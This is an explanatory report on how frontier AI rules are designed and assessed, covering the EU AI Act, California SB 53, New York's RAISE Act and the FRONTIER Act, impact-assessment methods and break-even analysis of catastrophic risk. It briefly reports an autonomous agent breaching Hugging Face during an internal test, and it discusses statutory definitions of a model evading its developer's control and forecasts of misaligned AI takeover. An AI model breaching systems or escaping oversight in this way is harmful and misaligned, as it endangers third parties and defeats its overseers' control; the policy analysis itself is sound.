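# Regulatory design for frontier AI: impact assessment, outcome-based rules, exemptions, sunset clauses and review

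## How governments design business rules, and the frontier AI laws they now have

Regulatory design is the choice of what form a rule takes once a government has decided what the rule is for. People drafting a rule for businesses must decide whether it is worth its cost, whether to specify the method firms use or only the result they must reach, which firms to exempt, whether the rule should expire, and how officials may change it later. Governments have long made these choices in fields such as food, pollution and workplace safety, and in the past few years several have had to make them for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

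### Five choices in one workplace rule

Cutting or grinding concrete releases fine crystalline silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, lowered the exposure that employers may allow to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

Before issuing the rule, OSHA estimated that it would prevent more than 600 deaths a year and that its yearly benefits would exceed its costs by about $7.7 billion. This kind of government estimate, which also considers alternatives, is called a regulatory impact assessment. OSHA could have some confidence in its assessment because researchers had followed exposed workers for decades and knew roughly how many fell ill at each level of dust.

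The limit is an outcome-based rule because it sets a result that an employer can reach by wetting the dust, extracting it or reorganising the work. Measuring the air on a building site is inconvenient, so OSHA added a prescriptive alternative for construction, a table that lists common tasks and the tool and precautions for each. A builder who follows the table in full does not have to measure the air. The employer also has a management-based duty to write a plan that identifies the dusty tasks and describes how the firm will control the dust.

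OSHA based its exemption on exposure. The construction rule does not apply where the dust will stay below half the limit under any foreseeable conditions, so a five-person firm that saws concrete all day has to comply, while a large firm whose staff are hardly exposed to the dust does not. An exemption based on headcount would have excused the small firm and left its workers unprotected.

OSHA's 2016 silica rule has no sunset clause, which would make it lapse on a set date unless renewed. A review clause is milder because it leaves the rule in force and only requires officials to evaluate it by a certain date. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 contains a general review clause, which requires US agencies to re-examine within ten years any rule that significantly burdens many small firms. To change the silica limit, OSHA would have to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer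 them. The limits it replaced in 2016 dated from 1971, and a similar 45-year gap would be a problem for frontier AI, where the leading products change several times a year.

### What the frontier AI laws regulate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers produce such a model by training: they run vast amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations this takes, written in FLOP. The count is a total. (Engineers also use a similar abbreviation for a chip's speed, in operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse.)

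US legislators have settled on 10^26 computing operations as the threshold for a frontier model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. In the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, so duties can apply before the model is finished.

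Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, whether through an app, a paid connection for other firms' software, or published weights. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for instance to write code or test computer security, and can start well before release.

A bill that covers only deployed models can miss serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing,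 whereas the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the breach that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use by requiring large developers to set out how they decide on it and to report any catastrophic risk that arises from it.

### The statutory meaning of catastrophic risk

The US laws aim at a narrow band of harm. In the FRONTIER Act, whose wording closely follows California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

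- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance not otherwise publicly available;
- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and any harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

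Every condition must hold, and the single-incident requirement excludes many harms. If a model helped 5,000 swindlers take $300,000 each in separate frauds, the $1.5 billion total would still fall outside the definition. Legislators would need another law to cover slow or scattered harms, and the states have passed many laws on particular uses of AI.

European law covers a wider range of harms. The EU AI Act uses the term systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists infrastructure disruption, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation among the harms that EU rules cover. According to the same comparison, current US bills set their thresholds for loss of life at between 50 and 100 deaths. A company active in both markets may therefore have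 to study manipulation for the European regulator but not in California.

### The laws and bills

| Measure | Date and status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Adopted June 2024; European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report incidents |
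| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Similar duties, plus a compulsory third-party evaluation |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced February 2025 | State approval of private bodies that verify AI developers' safety practices |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced February 2025 | Enrolment and conduct rules for AI auditors |
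| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee, under revision | Safety frameworks, audits, independent verification, incident reports |

The state laws grew out of a failed California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. SB 53, from the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, followed within months. Center Forward (2026), a US policy group, describes the law's core as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act has been signed but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's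 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

CSIS finds four duties in all nine frameworks it compares. Developers must write and maintain a safety framework, assess the risks of their models, take measures against those risks, and publish the framework, usually with commercially sensitive parts blacked out. Nearly all nine also require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. The required assessment is a developer risk assessment, in which a company studies the harm its own model could do. It is separate from a regulatory impact assessment, which examines whether the law is worth its cost.

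All four duties are mainly management-based. They are much closer to the written dust plan than to the dust limit, because the developer must plan, test and disclose, but the law does not set a limit on the danger that may remain. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the very largest developers by requiring their mitigations to leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk.

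The laws differ on whether developers must undergo outside evaluation. Legislators added a compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act also included one, which was dropped because of fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois made the evaluation compulsory. SB 813 and AB 1405 focus instead on the private bodies that would do the evaluations.

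CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law, and the history of SB 1047 supports this. But this is evidence about which proposals can pass. Legislators who borrowed from company practice were bound to write similar laws, so the similarity is not evidence of whether the shared duties make a catastrophe less likely. SB 53, the oldest of the three state laws, has been in force for less than a year.

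The federal executive branch has so far relied on voluntary measures. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a framework through which developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. On 29 September, he and six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

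### The FRONTIER Act after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act began as the catastrophic-risk rules in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the two split up the draft because the full bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the act.

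As introduced, the bill places more duties on developers with higher revenue and spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, which could access unredacted records at any time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it, including its development and internal use.

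In return, developers would get preemption under the July text, which means federal law displaces state law. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the statutes the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and people use AI, and their laws protecting minors.

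In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a changed bill. It would now let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. For example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if the federal deadline were longer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

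She had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That leaves two versions in circulation, and commentators sometimes confuse them with each other or with the June draft. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, attacked the bill at a panel on 1 December for preempting state law for three years. The three-year limit was in the June draft but is not in the summary of the July bill.

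At the same event Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one standard across all fifty states, partly because inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. This is a serious argument about AI law in general, but it is weaker against the frontier statutes, which apply to companies able to pay for 10^26 operations. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give industry a common standard without undoing the states' work.

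Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The new majorities will make passage in the House easier, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that preempts state law. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore treats the scope and timing of any statute as uncertain.

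Trahan's bill also has rivals. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with a federal floor. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

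## Regulatory impact assessment and its use on AI rules so far

OSHA's estimate for silica dust followed a procedure that governments set out in guidance for their officials. US agencies use Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the White House. British departments use the Treasury's Green Book, and the European Commission uses its Better Regulation Guidelines. All three list the steps in much the same order, though they use different terms.

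### From the problem to the preferred option

Officials first state the problem and explain why firms and their customers will not solve it themselves. They usually look for a market failure, such as pollution that harms people other than the polluter. Next they set the baseline, a description of what would happen if the government did nothing, and then count only differences from it.

The baseline can include expected changes. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a consultancy's study for the UK government, uses a baseline in which Britain adds no AI rules while the EU goes ahead with its AI Act. The baseline matters a good deal for the frontier laws because they resemble what large developers already do. Requiring a company to run tests it already runs costs little, but it also adds little safety unless the company would otherwise have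 dropped the tests later.

The assessment then sets out options, which should include some that need no new duties, such as publishing information or leaving the matter to a voluntary standard. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, published in March 2026, lists four options: do nothing, strengthen copyright, let developers copy works freely for text and data mining, or let them do so unless right holders object. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells US agencies to consider requiring a result instead of a method, and to consider lighter duties for smaller firms.

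Officials then estimate the compliance cost of each option, mainly by multiplying the hours of work each firm would need by an hourly wage and the number of firms. To estimate benefits, they predict how many deaths, injuries or losses the rule would prevent and give each a money value. Where they lack data like OSHA's exposure data, they describe the benefits in words or use break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce a risk to be worth its cost.

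Costs and benefits fall in different years, so officials discount them. A benefit of B that arrives in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 2%, $100 million in thirty years is worth about $55 million today. At 3% it is worth $41 million, and at 7% only $13 million. Firms start paying for a safety rule at once, while much of the harm it prevents may be far in the future, so a high discount rate makes the rule look less worthwhile.

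Analysts then vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes. The UK government's assessment of the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* used a 3.5% discount rate and tested its assumptions with confidence bands or Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with different inputs. Analysts also check whether small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost, and decide what data to collect once the rule is in force so that it can be evaluated later.

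Outside reviewers check some of this work, but not always the part that matters most to the public. *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), an opinion from the UK's independent Regulatory Policy Committee, confirmed the government's estimate that the bill would save businesses £208.5 million a year. The government also claimed a total net benefit of nearly £10 billion, but the committee's formal rating covers only the business-cost figure and the small-firm assessment. A department can therefore pass with a weak estimate of the benefits to everyone else.

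### US guidance after the changes of 2025

The Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the new version replaced discount rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%. According to a text on the American Economic Association's site, the rate was lower for more distant effects, falling to 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172. The National Law Review notes that officials calculated the new rate by almost the same method as in 2003, with newer data.

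The White House's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the September 2003 version. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, less than a year after agencies had begun applying the 2023 version to proposed rules.

A federal agency must therefore again explain why a rule is needed, compare alternatives, report benefits and costs at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and describe who gains and who loses. If the rule's yearly effects exceed $1 billion, the agency must also analyse the uncertainty formally, with probabilities. It may add a lower discount rate as a further test for effects on later generations, which lets it give somewhat more weight to harms that are remote and very large.

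The same order separately limits new rules regardless of their benefits. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Administration Issues Deregulatory Order Undermining Agency Decision Making* explains that an agency proposing a rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and that the total cost of new rules, after offsets, must be well below zero. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage would pass the test in Circular A-4, but the agency would still have to find more than $1 billion of savings elsewhere.

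Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress or the states. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, agencies might have to assess the rules they wrote under it, such as those on licensing verification bodies, but nobody would have to assess the act itself in this way.

### Colorado and the assessments that companies write

Legislators often use "impact assessment" to mean an assessment of an AI system rather than of a proposed rule. Colorado's 2024 AI law required one from businesses that use high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Each year the business would have had to describe the system's purpose, its data and the risk that it would discriminate. This is the same kind of document as the developer risk assessments in SB 53.

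On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed Colorado's AI law before any business had to write an impact assessment under it. The law had been postponed and was due to take effect on 30 June. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes the replacement as a narrower set of duties on the use of AI, which requires disclosure and a right to human review of important decisions and which only the attorney general can enforce. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

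A government's regulatory impact assessment can estimate what it would cost companies to write their own assessments. California has made such an estimate, and its figures appear below.

### The European Commission's estimate for the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and published its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) with it. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to compulsory duties for every AI system. It chose compulsory duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the others.

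Outside researchers produced the cost figures in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They estimated the staff time and other spending that each duty would require for a single AI product. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the estimates covered both paperwork and the cost of changing the product. The Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists €6,000 to €7,000 per application in one-off compliance costs, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission estimated total compliance costs for all businesses and public authorities at €100 million to €500 million.

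That total depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, disputed the assumption that 10% do. He thought the legal definition covered a much larger share and asked Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment. Frontier Economics also complained that the supporting study gave no reasoning for the figure. If the true share were 20%, the total cost would roughly double.

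A longer dispute concerned quality management systems, the internal procedures a firm uses to control how it designs and checks its products, which the act requires for high-risk AI. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that helped write the supporting study, estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for upkeep. The Commission left these costs out of its total. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff argued that most AI companies already had such systems and that counting them would be misleading.

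That baseline reasoning is sound if the premise is true. But at the lower figure, about 520 firms starting from nothing would together spend €100 million, the Commission's entire low estimate.

Critics, by contrast, overstated the cost of the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that it would cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission replied that the centre had overestimated how many AI systems would face the strict duties. CEPS added that a firm pays the full cost of setting up a quality management system only once, and only if it doesn't already have one.

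In its 2021 estimate, the European Commission assumed that companies would comply through harmonised technical standards, which specify for engineers what will satisfy the law. In its 2025 proposal to amend the act, however, the Commission acknowledged that those standards were missing and that such delays could raise compliance costs significantly.

The Commission described the benefits, such as greater trust in AI, but did not put a value on them. Its internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first draft a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021. The published assessment gives a rough estimate, under its own assumptions, of what the 2021 proposal might have cost, but it cannot show that the benefits were larger.

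### Frontier Economics' model for the UK

For the UK government, Frontier Economics compared two possible systems of AI regulation with the baseline over the ten years from 2023 to 2032. In the first, a new central regulator would check high-risk AI before it went on sale. In the second, existing regulators would each handle AI in their own field, and firms would assess themselves. The consultants interviewed seven AI businesses, held a workshop with seven more, and spoke to one regulator and two experts.

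They started from 1,506 British AI firms and the staff-time estimates in the EU's supporting study. They assumed that a small firm sells two AI products, a medium one five and a large one ten, which gave these yearly compliance costs per firm:

| Duty | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central regulator: high-risk systems | £67,812 | £169,531 | £282,517 |
| Central regulator: transparency for other systems that deal with people | £5,503 | £13,757 | £27,513 |
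| Existing regulators: high-risk systems | £59,519 | £148,797 | £252,359 |
| Existing regulators: minimum duties for all other systems | £5,767 | £14,418 | £28,836 |

Frontier then modelled more of the effects of these costs than the Commission had. In its model, firms pass half the cost on to customers, who buy less. A firm leaves the market if the remaining cost exceeds its profit, and firms that stay cut their research. Frontier also estimated how investors would react to uncertainty and what the regulators would cost. It estimated that a central body would cost £38 million to set up and would need 500 staff, at about £100,000 each per year.

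Frontier found that bans would cost the industry more revenue than any other part of the rules, and that using existing regulators would cost it less overall than a central regulator would. The second finding is weaker than it looks because it relies on assumed differences between the two. Using risk levels supplied by the government, the consultants assumed that a central regulator would ban 3.2% of AI firms. They halved that figure for existing regulators because interviewees thought specialists would target firms more precisely. They also halved the share of high-risk firms and the effect on investors for existing regulators. Frontier calls the comparison of bans "assumption-driven".

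Consumer trust is the only benefit in the model. Frontier assumed that transparency duties would raise affected customers' trust by half a point on a five-point scale, then used a study of online shopping to convert trust into sales. The result was a 0.38% rise in people's intention to buy AI products under a central regulator and a 0.81% rise under existing regulators. This is a benefit to AI companies, and the consultants described the estimate as indicative.

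Frontier did not estimate how much harm either system would prevent, but it gave an illustration using two hypothetical percentages. An earlier study had put the yearly cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and regulation cut the chance of it by 10%, the gain would be roughly £100 million a year. Frontier also discussed trade friction with the EU but did not estimate its cost.

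The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) puts the preferred option's net present social value at minus £351.1 million and its net cost to business at £29.7 million a year. Frontier warned that anyone who looked only at the numbers might conclude that AI regulation brings only costs, and that caution applies to these figures.

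### California's automated-decision rules and the AEI critique

California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment for any agency regulation with an economic effect above $50 million in a year. Its privacy agency commissioned one in 2024 for draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The draft required businesses that handle personal data in risky ways to weigh the risks against the benefits, and to stop if the risks were greater. It also required businesses that use software for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to tell people and let them opt out.

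In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes how California's economists estimated the cost of risk assessments. They allowed 120 hours for a company's first assessment at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to write one, so they averaged the totals for 25%, 50% and 100% of them, which gave $207 million. Later years would cost 15 to 30% of that.

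The estimated first-year cost for automated decisions was $835 million, based on 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time. The estimate for the whole package was about $3.4 billion, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits.

These figures describe the 2024 draft, which the agency narrowed before adopting the rules in 2025. The economists put a value on one benefit, the losses companies would avoid because security audits would reduce cyberattacks. They gave no comparable figure for fairer decisions about jobs or housing.

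Rinehart objects to averaging the three scenarios. He argues that if a rule may reach every business, the main estimate should be the cost of that outcome. He has a point that the average hides the uncertainty, and nothing suggests that the scenarios were equally likely. But his preferred estimate assumes that all 52,326 businesses would comply, although the draft covered only certain uses of data, so it works better as an upper limit.

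His point about wages is stronger. Small firms often have no compliance staff and must hire consultants. At $148 an hour, a market rate he cites for cybersecurity work, the same 120 hours cost $17,760.

His ten-year totals are unreliable. He puts the state's figures at $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. The yearly amounts he quotes, discounted at the 2% he uses, add up to about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. The published totals are about ten times too high, and the error carries over into his estimates for full compliance. (He calls 2% the federal rate, although OMB had withdrawn it the month before.)

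Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the first risk assessment, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For automated decisions, ChatGPT's estimate of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the state's. He takes the results as a sign that governments systematically underestimate costs, though he calls all the estimates "heroic". To support that claim about governments, he would have to test the method on rules whose actual costs are known. A federal audit he cites found errors in both directions, with one estimate $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

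### The missing assessments for frontier models

None of these studies covers the companies that train frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Governments and members of Parliament added these duties during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, after the Commission had finished its assessment. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess their own major amendments only when they think it appropriate and necessary. Neither appears to have published an assessment of these duties, so the part of the AI Act that matters most for frontier developers probably never had an impact assessment.

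No published estimate of costs and benefits seems to exist for the American measures SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act. California's assessment requirement covers regulations that agencies write, so it does not apply to the duties that SB 53 places on developers directly by statute. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee has approved it, and the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. The Office would mainly estimate the effect on the federal budget, but would also report whether the cost to private firms exceeds a set level.

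The closest figure comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to answer government questions every quarter. Rinehart reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. That comes to about $33,500 per company at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers.

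Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. According to AI Central, the June draft of the federal bill sets the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million. Even the top of the suggested range is less than 0.2% of that. Audits and independent verification would cost more than answering a questionnaire, but nobody has published a figure for them.

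A fair estimate of the costs is still possible, because the companies are few and already do much of the required work, but the benefits are harder to estimate. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis does not fit AI rules easily, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the worst harms could be close to existential.

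## Weighing rare catastrophes and lost benefits in an impact assessment

Officials assessing a frontier AI rule have no equivalent of OSHA's decades of data on silica workers. No known AI incident has met the US laws' definition of a catastrophe, so officials have no past rate to project forward. Even if they did, models change so quickly that a rate measured on one generation might not hold for the next.

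Forecasters disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe and answer different questions, so their forecasts do not give officials the number they need. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of AI development, uses the 75% probability of catastrophe given by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and also tries 25%, from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The 75% applies to 18 months of development at full speed, while the 25% is the chance that misaligned AI takes over at some point before 2100. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses the 75% and states that its numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the risk. For an impact assessment, officials would need to know how much a particular rule changes the probability of catastrophe in a given year.

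Catastrophic losses are also hard to fit into the usual method. A government can compensate people for a flood and rebuild the town, but it cannot reverse an extinction or, perhaps, the spread of an engineered disease. If a rule delays useful AI, people lose benefits such as new medicines or cheaper software, and an assessment counts these lost benefits as costs of the rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites such opportunity costs as a reason for states and cities to regulate AI less.

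### Break-even analysis of a $100 million rule

Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, whenever unquantified effects are likely to be important. For a rule aimed at one kind of catastrophe, the formula is:

required cut in annual probability = annual cost of the rule / loss from the catastrophe

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year. If the catastrophe would cause a $1 billion loss, the rule must lower the catastrophe's yearly probability by 10 percentage points to break even. For a $100 billion loss, a cut of 0.1 points is enough. For a $10 trillion loss, it is 0.001 points, or one chance in 100,000. These inputs and those in the table below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real frontier AI rule.

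US agencies commonly value a life at $10 million. At that value, the 50 deaths in the US definition of catastrophic risk come to $500 million, so a $100 million rule would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that size by 20 percentage points to justify its cost. A rule is unlikely to achieve that, so its supporters have to argue that it would prevent much larger catastrophes, or many smaller harms as well.

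A smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a cheaper duty. The highest cost critics suggested for the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule comes to about $12 million a year across 15 companies. To cover that, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by about 0.012 percentage points.

A cost of delay can change the answer completely. The table adds the value of benefits lost each year to the $100 million that firms spend on compliance:

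| Loss from the catastrophe | No delay | $1 billion a year lost to delay | $10 billion a year lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 points | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| $100 billion | 0.1 points | 1.1 points | 10.1 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 points | 0.011 points | 0.101 points |

If the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is 0.5%, the expected loss is $500 million a year. A rule that costs $1.1 billion a year would therefore cost more than the expected loss it prevents, even if it eliminated the risk.

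Estimates of the losses from delay need the same scrutiny as estimates of catastrophe. Users can usually keep working with the previous model during a delay, so they lose only the improvement the new one would have brought. If a new model would give its users $12 billion of benefits in a year, a month's delay would therefore usually cost them less than $1 billion. A rule may also reduce the risk less than expected if it slows careful developers while careless ones elsewhere carry on.

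The formula assumes that firms pay in the same year that the risk falls. If they pay now to prevent a loss thirty years away, a 7% discount rate makes the required cut in risk about 7.6 times larger.

### What break-even analysis can decide

In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for cases of this kind. Sunstein is a law professor who headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews federal rules. His example is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. The department went ahead partly because the usual value of a life leaves out the anguish of parents who run over their own children. On Sunstein's figures, such unquantified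 benefits had to be worth at least about $200 million for the rule to break even, but the department never made a formal break-even calculation.

Without some discipline, he admits, the method may amount to little more than a hunch. He wants agencies to look first for a lower or upper limit on the benefit. They can also compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a life. If neither is possible, they should say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be worth its cost. Officials assessing a frontier AI rule would often have to take this last option, since they can put a price on deaths and damage but have little basis for setting limits on their probability.

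In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, the Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably put bounds on it. He lists disasters that agencies failed to take seriously beforehand, including the use of airliners as weapons and the flooding of nuclear reactors by a tsunami. He thinks groupthink and optimism could lead officials to set the upper bound too low and then ignore everything above it. One of his remedies is expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists from outside the agency. This would help with groupthink, but AI specialists disagree so much that the survey might produce a very wide range of estimates.

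Farber also points out that break-even analysis encourages all-or-nothing decisions. The Justice Department's standards against prison rape passed their break-even test easily, so commentators asked for stronger ones, but the department refused. The test had shown only that the standards were better than having none. To compare two versions of a rule, officials have to calculate the break-even point for the difference between them. For instance, if compulsory audits added $50 million a year to the cost of a disclosure law, they would have to cut the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by a further 0.05 percentage points to break even.

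### Expected value and the price of a life

Economists who are willing to assume a probability can calculate an expected value, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. To value deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, derived from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they pay $9 million to prevent one death on average.

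*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this to AI. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). Spread over twenty years, it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of his fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, or 3,000 times the cost of the rule in the example above.

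Jones supports the result by comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to reduce a risk of that size, but the virus was already killing people and epidemiologists could measure how fast. Voters may be less willing to pay for protection against a danger that experts dispute.

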